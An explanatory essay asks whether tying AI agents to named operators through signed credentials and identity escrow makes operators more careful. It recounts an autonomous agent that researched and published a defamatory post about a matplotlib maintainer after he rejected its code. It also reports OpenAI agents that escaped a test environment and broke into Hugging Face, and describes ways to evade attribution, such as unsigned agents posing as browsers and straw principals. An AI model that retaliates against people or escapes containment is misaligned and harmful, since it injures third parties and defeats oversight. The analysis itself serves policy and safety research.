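# Does Tracing an AI Agent's Actions to a Named Person Make Its Operator More Careful?

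## The proposal to put a named person behind every agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, editing code or buying things, with little step-by-step direction. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers, and since early 2026 individuals have also been able to leave one running on their own computer with access to the open internet. People who receive an agent's messages or code often cannot tell who started it. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have therefore proposed that agents carry a signed identity, a credential that others can check and trace to the person or company running the agent.

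The proposals have several purposes. A shop wants to know whether a customer really authorised a purchase, and a company wants to know which of its programs opened a file. Many of the proposals are also based on the assumption that an operator (the person or organisation that sets an agent running and on whose behalf it acts) will supervise the agent more closely if others can find them, and will stop it from burdening outsiders. A working identity system does not ensure this, because the operator does not write the agent's messages and may not read them until much later. A name on the credential can affect the agent's behaviour only by first changing what the operator does.

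### The matplotlib episode

Volunteers, including the software engineer Scott Shambaugh, maintain Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with around 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, and that the maintainers had responded with a rule that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change.

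In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", offered matplotlib a piece of code through GitHub, the site where the project does its work. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the code as an answer to an issue with the label "Good first issue", which proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh had written up that issue himself, and spent longer on the description and the benchmarks than the change itself would have taken him. The project sets such tasks aside so that beginners can learn on them, a purpose that an agent's contribution defeats. He closed the request. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth having from anyone.)

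The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a computer and keep working without a person present. After the refusal, it searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and looked online for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected code. The post accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. An apology later appeared on the same blog, but the attack stayed online. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within one 59-hour stretch of activity.

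Shambaugh says in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* that within a day the post was on the first page of Google results for his name. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It later took the article down and admitted the fabrication.

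A few days after the attack, the agent was still active on GitHub and no one had claimed it, so nobody knew whom to complain to. Shambaugh wrote of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. The account name led only to a persona. The operator later described a set-up that partly explains why the agent was hard to trace. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach, and it switched among models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it was doing.

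The operator eventually wrote anonymously to explain, and Shambaugh published the substance of the explanation. The operator described the agent as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders, look for projects, submit code and blog about its work, so that they could read the blog rather than receive messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator only told it to "act more professional".

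The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's character, which OpenClaw calls its soul document. It tells the agent that it is a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions, and that it should not back down when it is right. One line forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and allows everything else. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how tame the document was. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

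This account is open to question because its source is anonymous and had every reason to play down their part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no autonomous agent at all. He supports the first explanation by citing how quickly the long posts appeared and how the agent's writing style differed from the operator's, down to the shape of the apostrophes. A troll would also have had little reason to apologise and then attack nobody else. However, the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout those 59 hours, and no logs exist outside GitHub to show whether they did. The Internet Governance Project is more sceptical of such stories in general. Its *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers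 have an incentive to discover machine autonomy because it brings funding and attention. That incentive is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it does not account for the timing of the posts.

A single case cannot show that anonymity made the operator careless. The operator was anonymous and supervised almost nothing the agent did, and a stranger was harmed. But someone who sets up an agent as an experiment and tells it not to ask questions might well have ignored it under their own name too. If the operator's account is true, they did not foresee the attack, and the prospect of blame does little to prevent an outcome that a person has never considered.

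The days after publication are better evidence. By then the operator knew that the agent had caused trouble and could have shut it down, but left it running for six more days. If their employer and colleagues had been reading the same news with the operator's real name in it, the operator would have had strong reasons to act sooner. The operator stayed anonymous even when explaining themselves, and remarked on what "the mob" expected, which suggests that they thought being named would harm them. If, as is more likely, the operator did not order the attack, being traceable might have led them to cut the harm short but probably would not have prevented it. If they did order it, anonymity matters more, because a deliberate harasser has already thought about the harm and fear of discovery could be enough to deter them.

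### Authentication, attribution and accountability

The operator is a different party from the developer of the underlying model, unless the developer runs the agent itself. In the matplotlib case, the developers were the several companies whose models the agent used, and the operator was the person with the virtual machine. A third party, such as Shambaugh, is anyone affected by an agent's actions who is neither its operator nor its developer. Cost-shifting means gaining from an agent's work while outsiders bear part of the burden, such as lost time, damage or clean-up. MJ Rathbun's operator got an interesting experiment by sending some five-to-ten-word messages and left the clean-up to the maintainers.

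Discussions of agent identity tend to confuse three further ideas. *Authentication* is proof that a message or request comes from the holder of a particular key or account. GitHub had this all along, because whoever posted as crabby-rathbun had the credentials for that account. *Attribution* is a reliable link from an action to the agent that took it, and from that agent to a specific person or organisation. In this case, the public could trace actions only to the agent's account. *Accountability* means having to answer for an outcome and face consequences.

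Holding an operator accountable requires knowing who they are, but that is not enough. Even if Shambaugh had learned the operator's name on the first morning, he would still have needed somebody to act on it, perhaps a platform willing to ban the person, a court willing to award damages, or an employer who cared. He might also have chosen to do nothing. He did find clues that narrowed down the operator's location and demographic group, but he kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

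For a human employee the three usually occur together, which is the source of the intuition behind the proposals. A programmer who published a personal attack on a maintainer would know beforehand that colleagues could recognise them, remember it and mention it to the next employer. They could lose a job or a reference, and most people find public blame painful in itself. All of this bears on the programmer while they are deciding whether to publish. An agent has no wage or career to lose and can easily abandon its persona; MJ Rathbun's soul document describes every session as a fresh start, with a few editable files for memory. Training can make a model decline to write such a post, and Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT and Claude would decline if asked through their websites, but that restraint doesn't depend on the agent having anything to lose. Identity proposals try to restore the missing reasons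 for care through the operator, who does have a career and a bank account but is usually somewhere else when the agent acts.

### Who proposes what

Before dealing with an agent, a merchant might ask which software it is, whom it acts for, and what that person allowed it to do. Firms in payments and identity checking call this "Know Your Agent", after "know your customer", the rule that banks must verify who their clients are. Who gets identified depends on the service. One may identify the software's vendor, and another the customer behind the purchase. These checks are a business practice, and a merchant who skips them simply takes on more risk of fraud.

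In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached the matter through corporate security. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project to apply existing login and permission standards to agents. One part would link specific users to the agents that act for them, to control what each user delegates and to "maintain accountability" for automated actions. Another would link each logged action to the identity of the agent that took it. Together, these links would connect an agent's actions to a particular person inside an organisation. The paper is a draft for comment, and the project would produce a voluntary practice guide.

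Much of the paper consists of questions. It asks how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to achieve non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that whoever authorised an action cannot later deny it. It also asks how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, a problem that no credential solves. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk on NIST's next steps.

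NIST's first phase covers agents within enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases could include public-facing and individual agents. This choice affects what the idea can achieve, because employees are accountable to their managers even without an identity system. A log entry that names an employee goes to a manager who can already discipline that person. MJ Rathbun was the kind of agent that the first phase excludes, and its operator, as far as anyone knows, answered to nobody.

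Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the main attempt to write agent identity into American law. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill's central purpose is to promote competition by giving users a right to send an agent of their choice to large online platforms, which would have to admit it on fair terms. The draft set the threshold for a large platform at 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any of the previous twelve months, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

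The public register would name companies. Providers, the firms that operate or offer such agents, would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before using the guaranteed access. CyberScoop reports that the June draft would also have made providers link each agent to its human operator's identity. A provider that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but under the draft the FTC could not stop a platform from continuing to deal with it. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill assumes agents will use a separate access route and does not address an agent that controls a user's browser and acts as the user. An individual who runs an agent through an ordinary account, as MJ Rathbun's operator did on GitHub, seems to fall outside the scheme.

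Unlike Shambaugh's complaint, the bill is also mainly concerned with an agent's accountability to its own user. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presented the draft with the statement that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve", and most of the duties are to protect the user's data, obey the user's instructions and keep records the user can inspect. A ban on managing a user's dealings in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable harm might also cover harm to outsiders. But the bill does not settle who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something nobody authorised.

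Warner introduced the bill on the day that OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and the public knew this five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Better records might have shortened that delay, but the incident suggests that having a known operator is not a sufficient safeguard, because OpenAI had its reputation and a great deal of money at stake and its agents still escaped.

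Two further efforts concern how agents find and recognise one another. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, has an Agent Name Service, which does for agents roughly what the internet's domain name system does for websites. China's 2026 standards for agent interconnection cover how agents from different makers identify and call each other. Such systems primarily identify the agent, and its identity can be traced to a company or person only as far as the registrar checked who applied. Use of the name service is voluntary. China's Standardization Law reserves compulsory national standards for matters such as health, safety and national security, so technical rules for interconnection would ordinarily be recommended rather than compulsory.

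The proposals differ on whether the name should be a vendor's, a company's or an individual's, and none of the American ones, as written, would have required MJ Rathbun's operator to give anyone a name. A stricter law could require it, but would still depend on the assumption that an operator who can be traced will be careful, which holds only if five conditions are all met.

1. The trail reaches the right person. It has to end at whoever actually runs the agent and can change its behaviour, rather than at a software vendor, a stolen account or somebody who lent their name.

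2. Someone notices the harm and pursues it. Shambaugh discovered the attack because the agent sent him the link. Many costs that agents impose are smaller or more scattered, and a victim may never connect them to an agent or may decide that a complaint is not worth the effort.

3. The penalty matters to the operator. A person with no assets and no reputation in the field can be fully identified and still have little to fear, while for a large company a modest fine may be an ordinary expense.

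4. The operator can foresee the harm and limit it. If a mild character file and a rejected piece of code can lead to a public attack on a named individual, an operator may be willing to take precautions and not know which ones.

5. Supervising costs less than bearing the risk. Reading everything an agent writes before it goes out uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. An operator who understands the danger perfectly well may prefer to let it run and pay for the occasional disaster.

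## How an agent's action is tied to a person

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two links in attribution, from action to agent and from agent to person, need separate evidence. In the matplotlib case, only the link from agent to person was missing. A company lacks the other link if it knows which employee runs each of its agents but has no record of which agent deleted a file.

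### Signed web traffic

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text naming the visiting program. Anyone can copy the text, and an address often belongs to a cloud company that rents it out to others. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would replace these clues with a signature on each request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a draft dated 1 September 2026 and is still open to change. It was written by employees of Google and of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites.

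The scheme relies on a key pair, two mathematically related numbers called the private key and the public key. The company that provides the agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature, a string that depends on both the key and the text being signed. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to create a new signature. The company lists its public keys in a directory, usually a file at a fixed location on its website, so a site that has never dealt with the company can fetch the file and check a request.

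In slightly simplified notation, a signed request looks like this:

```
GET /prices                         # the page the agent wants
Host: shop.example                  # the website receiving the request
Signature-Agent: agents.example     # where the signer lists its public keys
Signature-Input:
   "@authority" "signature-agent"   # the parts that the signature covers
   created=1796428800               # time of signing, in seconds since 1970
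   expires=1796429100               # five minutes later
   keyid="pX4v..."                  # which of the listed keys to use
   tag="web-bot-auth"               # what the signature is for
Signature: "mT9c..."                # the signature itself
```

"@authority" is the name of the receiving website. The signature covers both that name and the location of the directory, so nobody can reuse it at a different site or pretend it came from a different signer. The draft recommends that a signature expire within 24 hours. The "keyid" is a fingerprint computed from the public key, and the "tag" lets a server distinguish these signatures from ones made for other purposes.

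The server checks whether it has stored the key from that directory, and fetches the directory if it hasn't. It then assembles the signed parts from the request it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches them. If the signature matches and has not expired, the server can log the visitor under the directory's address. The website decides under its own rules whether to admit, slow down or block the visitor.

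For this check to attribute requests correctly, the server has to store each key together with the directory it came from. Suppose an attacker lists a key in their own directory, the server stores it, and the attacker then signs a request with that key but names a well-known company's directory as the source. A server that looked up the key alone would find a valid signature and attribute the request to the company. The company could not notice or stop this, because the server would never contact its directory.

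The signature in the example does not cover the page or anything the agent sends to it, so someone who intercepted the request could attach the same signature to different content at the same site until it expired. An agent can also sign the page and a fingerprint of the content, but the draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and the extra step would burden every agent that sends large files. The minimal signature is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but leaves a gap for an agent that writes to people. On a post like the one about Shambaugh, it would show that the signer had contacted the site, but not that the signer had sent those words.

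Even a complete signature shows only that someone holding a listed key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent or whether its intentions are good. A signer can also abandon one directory and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their clients. If a thief copies the key, the owner can remove it from the directory, but servers that saved the old list will keep accepting the key until they refresh the list.

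The signing key will usually belong to a company. The Web Bot Auth draft proposes that an agent's provider sign its requests, so a platform with millions of users could sign for all of them with the same key. A website trying to identify one of those users would have to ask the platform which customer's agent made the request, and the platform would need to have kept the records and be willing to share them. The draft also warns against tying a key to an individual human, because websites could then use it to track that person. It suggests keys that represent a company, a role or a program instead. Web Bot Auth therefore gives websites a fairly dependable way to link a request to an agent service but, by design, not to a person.

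### Credentials that name a user

Delegation credentials are meant to identify the person behind an agent's actions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose building them from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their design uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorised the agent, what the agent may do and for how long.

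Suppose a user lets an agent buy train tickets for up to $200 until Friday. The rail company can check the permission before it sells a ticket, refuse a $900 fare, and keep the token as evidence of who authorised the purchase. The user has a record too, which could help if the agent exceeds its instructions. South and colleagues also suggest ways to translate permissions written in ordinary language into formal access rules that people can audit.

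A ban on harming people is harder to express in a delegation token than a price limit is. A token for MJ Rathbun's job would have included permission to publish blog posts, so it would not have stopped the agent from publishing the post that attacked Shambaugh. It would have shown who gave the agent that permission, but it would not have settled whether giving it makes that person responsible for everything the agent posts.

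How far an action can be traced also depends on who checked the user's identity. An employer's login system is connected to a payroll, so the NIST project can use the same protocols to identify a particular employee, but a free email account may be in any name. He and colleagues describe how commercial identity platforms such as Okta and Ping Identity try to close this gap by registering every agent and tying it to a verified human or organisational sponsor. Proposals for "human-anchored" identity apply the same idea to chains of agents. If a person's agent delegates work to a second agent, which delegates to a third, each must carry evidence linking it to that person.

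In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. This information might include safety certificates, past incidents or whom to contact to shut the system down. They compare the idea to aircraft records, where a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and records about the model apply to all 747s. They think IDs are most worthwhile for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

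Identifying the instance helps because thousands of copies of the same agent may be running at once for different users, and a provider can't act on a complaint if it can't tell which copy misbehaved. An ID doesn't have to include the user's name. A working contact address would have helped Shambaugh a good deal in the first days, when he mainly needed someone to switch the agent off. But an unnamed contact who ignores complaints has much less reason to be careful than one whose name is known.

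Binding Agent ID (BAID) goes furthest in tying a person to a particular program. The operator confirms their identity with a biometric check on their own device. The agent's program then runs in an environment that produces a mathematical proof that the unaltered program generated the result. He and colleagues say the scheme in effect treats the program itself as the identity. An ordinary key offers no such assurance, since anyone who obtains it can use it with any program.

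This would help in a dispute over whether somebody had swapped the agent's code. It is harder to apply to an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose behaviour depended on a character file, memory files it could edit, and language models running on other companies' computers. If the editable files are part of the verified program, every edit changes the identity and the operator has to approve it again. If they are left out, the proof omits much of what determines how the agent behaves. A proof about the program on the operator's machine also cannot show what happened inside a model running elsewhere, or whether the operator read anything the agent wrote.

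### China's split-knowledge system

All of these designs let some business, whether a website, a platform or a login provider, see or find out who the operator is. A national system in China would verify the operator's legal identity but hide it from every business the agent deals with. Under this method, which He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding", one government agency stores the person's identity and another stores the connection to the agent.

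People involved in the project wrote this description of the system. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for state bodies involved in it. Outsiders cannot inspect the system. The paper is still useful because its writers acknowledge several weaknesses that a promotional account would have left out.

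The Ministry of Public Security (公安部), which runs the police, holds the identity half and operates a national service that confirms who people are online. The legal basis for the service is the ministry's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025. These regulations provide for identifiers made of letters and digits that contain no readable personal details. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the agent half. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives each agent an address that resembles an email address, but stores nothing that connects the agent to its owner.

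An individual registers in two stages.

1. The person opens the State Information Center's application, which sends them to the police ministry's service for a face check. The ministry returns a confirmation and a reference number that it uses for this person only in dealings with the Center. The Center then issues the person a digital identifier without learning their name. This happens once per person.

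2. The person installs the Center's connector, a piece of software through which the agent reaches the identity system, on their own computer, phone or cloud account. Each agent has its own key pair, and the person registers its public key with the Center. The Center issues a credential that connects the key to the person's digital identifier. Further agents need only this second stage.

Afterwards, the ministry can match the reference number to a name but has no record of the agent, while the Center can match it to the agent but has no name. Businesses do not receive the number, in the credential or elsewhere. For companies, the check uses the state's register of organisations, where identity is already largely public.

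When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, the connector creates a new proof that the agent belongs to a verified person or organisation. The service checks the proof and keeps it as a record linking the action to the agent. If the agent then commits fraud, a legal authority can take the record to the State Information Center and compel it to hand over the reference number. The authority can then compel the Ministry of Public Security to provide the name that matches the number. Neither agency sees both steps of the trace, and only the authority can connect the record to the name.

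He et al. point out that no Chinese law currently requires agents to register with this system, so the pressure to register depends on how many services refuse agents without a credential. Someone planning to misuse an agent can leave it unregistered or pay another person to register it. The single face check makes paying someone cheaper, because a person who has passed it once can register any number of agents.

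The authors wrote before the system opened and expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. That launch is unconfirmed. A separate Chinese scheme, easily confused with this one, began issuing agent identities that summer. It follows seven guiding documents on agent interconnection that China's standards administration announced on 26 June, partly to address weak traceability, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. In July, more than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes under those documents, the Chinese news site 每经网 reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

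There are therefore no published figures on how often anyone has traced an agent through the split-knowledge system, or on whether registered operators supervise more closely. He and his colleagues plan to publish the number of traces where government rules allow. They have committed in advance not to treat a low number as proof of success, because it could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it.

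### How finely to record what an agent does

A scheme can identify every operator correctly and still not record what their agents did. He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a record tied to a registered agent, and describe several ways a designer could set its limits. An agent might prove its identity once, when it opens a session, and leave no further proof of what it does until the session ends. It might instead prove its identity for each call, meaning each separate request to a service, or sign every message.

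Finer records connect more of an agent's conduct to its operator, but they also create a more detailed history of the operator's affairs. The Chinese system records individual calls, but only at services that ask for proof. The paper describing it leaves open whether agents will also sign the content of messages within a session. Without that signature, a retained proof could show that an agent contacted a service at a certain minute, but an investigator would need the service's own logs to learn what the agent wrote. If the agent posts an attack on a site that asks for no proof, the identity system has no record of it, and the victim has to find the operator through ordinary detective work.

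Checking each call provides evidence and also lets the registry stop an agent quickly. When the registry cancels a credential, the change takes effect almost at once, because the agent fails its next check at every service that asks for proof.

The records become less precise when an agent starts sub-agents to work on parts of a task. If the sub-agents use the parent's connector, they also use its key pair, so nobody can tell from the records which agent acted. This makes little difference to a court that only wants the owner's name, since the agents all belong to the same person, but it makes it harder for the owner to prevent a repeat. An operator who learns that one of twenty sub-agents sent threatening messages, but not which one or on what instructions, may have no better option than to shut down all of them. Separate connectors would avoid this problem, but each agent would then need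 its own registration.

### Public names and escrowed names

The designs differ as much in who can see the operator's name as in how they establish it.

| Design | Action to agent | Agent to person | Who can learn the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, usually only to the agent's provider | No | The provider, if it keeps records of its customers |
| Delegation credentials | Yes, if services log the tokens | Yes, as far as the login provider checked | The login provider and services that receive the user's token |
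| Agent IDs | Yes, to a single running instance | Optional | Depends on what information the ID carries |
| BAID | Yes, to an exact program | Yes, through a biometric check | Those who can verify the binding |
| Split-knowledge binding | Yes, for calls to services that ask for proof | Yes, through two agencies | A legal authority that compels both agencies |

Public naming would do the most to restore the social pressure that a human employee feels, but it would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. An agent might book someone's medical appointments, buy their groceries and write to their landlord. If it showed their legal name each time, any company that collected the records could assemble a detailed picture of their life. A small business might reveal its suppliers and plans to competitors in the same way. Public naming also lets strangers punish people without establishing what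 happened, which is why Shambaugh kept his clues about the operator to himself.

The usual reply is that a trustworthy third party can hold the name and release it only under agreed conditions, an arrangement cryptographers call identity escrow. He and colleagues place their system in a line of research that goes back to David Chaum's argument in the 1980s that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone. They also argue that some route to the operator is unavoidable, since no major jurisdiction allows fully anonymous digital finance or contracts at scale, and that the choice is how tightly to restrict that route. This argument is persuasive for agents that move money, but less so for agents that post comments or contribute code, because people in many countries do these things under pseudonyms without registering with anyone.

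Escrow addresses much of the privacy concern about companies. In the Chinese design, a shop or platform doesn't have the owner's name, so it can't sell or leak it. It can still follow an agent's public address across services and sometimes work out who owns the agent from what it does, for instance if it keeps making appointments for the same household. One agency holds the names and another holds the ag*records*, so a thief or dishonest official who got into only one of them could not match agents to names from its records alone.

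This protection weakens some of the pressure on operators. A victim cannot look up the person responsible and has to persuade a legal authority to begin a trace. That is a normal step after a large fraud, but many victims would not bother over an insulting blog post or a few hours of wasted volunteer time, and many authorities would not take the case. Platforms also lose some power, because an operator whose agent they ban can register another and return under a new address. The registry can cut off all of a person's agents, but only after a formal request from an authorised government agency.

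He and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they are mainly interested in legal remedies, and they argue that a damaged reputation does not compensate the victim. That is true, but a person deciding how closely to watch an agent may worry more about embarrassment at work than about a lawsuit. Escrow removes most of the worry about embarrassment but keeps the worry about a lawsuit, so it should do more to prevent serious wrongdoing than to prevent the small, scattered harms that careless operators cause others. Victims abroad would have even less leverage, since countries have no agreements to recognise one another's agent identities, and a foreign victim would need the help of Chinese authorities to obtain a name.

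The other difficulty is that both halves of the Chinese system belong to the same state. He and colleagues state that a government that can compel both agencies can identify any registered operator, and no technical barrier prevents it from doing so improperly or, if the law allows, in bulk. The system does not notify the person identified. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to reconstruct a complete trace, because it would need to hold both halves. The separation that protects operators from a single curious official therefore also makes systematic abuse harder to detect. The State Information Center can also see that a group of agents has one owner and build a profile of their activity, and a single demand to the police ministry would connect that profile to a name.

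A cryptographic threshold scheme could offer stronger protection. Several parties would each hold part of the information needed to reveal a name, and a minimum number would have to cooperate. If too few agreed, the trace would be mathematically impossible, whatever a court or minister ordered. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. They chose the split between agencies because the police ministry's service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding it. They add that a government would probably appoint all the parties anyway, so the parties' independence would again depend on politics. Giving a share to a body outside the state's control would help, but that body could then veto legitimate investigations, which few governments would accept.

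European digital identity wallets let users choose what to disclose, so that no central authority has the power to trace them. This weakens accountability because an operator whose agent has caused harm can choose to disclose nothing.

He and colleagues conclude that escrow is appropriate only where operators have more to fear from companies than from the state and where courts effectively restrain whoever can order a trace. They decline to judge whether China meets those conditions. The conditions affect more than privacy, because operators take care to avoid whatever is likely to get them traced. If courts order traces only for fraud and similar harms, a registered operator has a reason to protect the people their agent deals with. If officials can also order traces over political criticism, the operator has a reason to keep the agent from offending officials, and may watch it very closely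 without taking any more care over what it does to strangers.

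## Where the trail fails to reach the responsible person

An identity system can reliably identify an operator who registers truthfully and keeps control of the key. But operators can also stay outside the system, use someone else's identity, or act through so many other agents and companies that the trail ends at the wrong party. Requiring identification would close some of these gaps completely and make others more profitable to exploit.

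### Agents that never sign

Most agents still don't sign their web requests, which is the simplest way to leave no trail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation for 30 agents, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Seven had a published name and list of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

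The survey counts products rather than visits, so it doesn't show what share of agent traffic is signed. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes an arrangement in which a platform signs for all its users. A few large platforms could raise the share quickly this way, but their signatures still wouldn't identify the user.

A law requiring agents to sign their requests would probably cover most commercial agents, because their makers are known companies that a regulator can fine. It would be much less effective against someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran the agent on a machine they controlled and could have removed any software that signed its requests.

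That operator at least used models hosted by several companies, each of which had an account to look up. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can run entirely on the operator's own hardware, where no company sees the instructions or holds payment details. Lawmakers could require developers to release such models only with signing software attached, but operators could remove it, and copies already downloaded would keep working. A compulsory scheme could reach these agents only if the services they try to use refused visitors without a credential.

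### Borrowed identities

If a thief copies an operator's signing key, the trail leads to the victim. If an account holder sells other people access to a model account, the provider's records lead to the seller. Compulsory identification could make both problems worse, because a working credential is worth money once every service demands one. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. A law could also require resellers to record their own customers, which would work on resellers who want to run a legal business.

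A straw principal is a real person registered as responsible for an agent that somebody else runs. He and colleagues list this among the attacks that China's split-knowledge system cannot prevent. The person behind the agent pays or coerces someone into passing the face check, or passes it with a stolen identity. The system's cryptography stops anyone from forging a registration, but it doesn't help when the registration is genuine. He and colleagues write that every real-name registration scheme has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Requiring a new face check for each agent would raise the price of a straw principal but would not end the trade. Compulsory registration would increase demand, because people who want to avoid being traced can currently choose not to register.

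Finding a straw is still better than finding nobody, because the straw may know who recruited them and has a strong reason to tell investigators. But investigators would have to conduct interviews and examine payment records, which they are unlikely to do when the harm is small.

An owner can also hide behind a shell company by registering the agents under its name and closing it when complaints arrive. A compulsory scheme could require the names of the human owners, but this helps only if someone checks them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An agent would therefore need the certificate to sign a contract or borrow money, but could leave it off when posting an insult or submitting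 bad code, because neither act needs legal recognition.

### Chains of agents

Arbel and his co-authors also describe a fictional case, set in 2030, in which a person lets an assistant speed up their home internet, tapping "Yes" and declining to read the technical details. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent identifying itself as a particular version of Claude had approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist.

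If every agent in the story had signed its messages, investigators would know who ran each one. They would still have to decide who was responsible when one agent found the open network, another suggested using it and a third agreed. Each operator could truthfully say that their agent did only a small and harmless-looking part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop where several participants wanted identity markers and a record of each handover to travel with an agent from system to system.

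Even if identification were compulsory, the trail would reach the responsible person only if every agent in the chain passed the record on, including agents in other countries. A single unsigned agent would break it. A rule could then hold the last identifiable operator responsible. This would be harsh in some cases, but it would give operators a good reason to keep their agents from dealing with unsigned ones.

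### The selection problem

If a scheme is voluntary, signed agents could cause far fewer complaints than unsigned ones even if signing changed nobody's behaviour, so the difference would not by itself show that signing works.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 operators, 800 are careful and 200 are careless. In a given month, 1% of the careful operators and 10% of the careless ones cause a complaint, so there are 8 + 20 = 28 complaints. Signing then becomes available, and 700 careful operators and 20 careless ones adopt it, but nobody changes their behavior.

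| Group | Careful | Careless | Complaints | Complaints per 100 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 700 | 20 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1.25 |
| Unsigned | 100 | 180 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 6.8 |

Unsigned operators now look more than five times as troublesome, but the total is still 28. The signature helps a website sort careful operators from careless ones when deciding whom to admit, but it has not made any operator more careful. To detect a change in care, a researcher would have to follow the same operators before and after they began to sign, or count all the harm before and after signing became mandatory, including harm that moved elsewhere.

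Signatures may also stop separating honest operators from dishonest ones. Once websites treat signed visitors better, dishonest operators have a reason to sign too, and a signature becomes weaker evidence of good conduct.

### Refusing agents that do not sign

Supporters of signing can reply that services could require signatures instead of relying on careless operators to volunteer them. If GitHub, the large shops and the main email providers refused unsigned agents, nearly everyone who wanted to run a useful agent would have to sign. This only works if services can recognise agents that pretend to be people. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical traces distinguished all six tested agents from human visitors, though some of the agents got past all of the researchers' defences.

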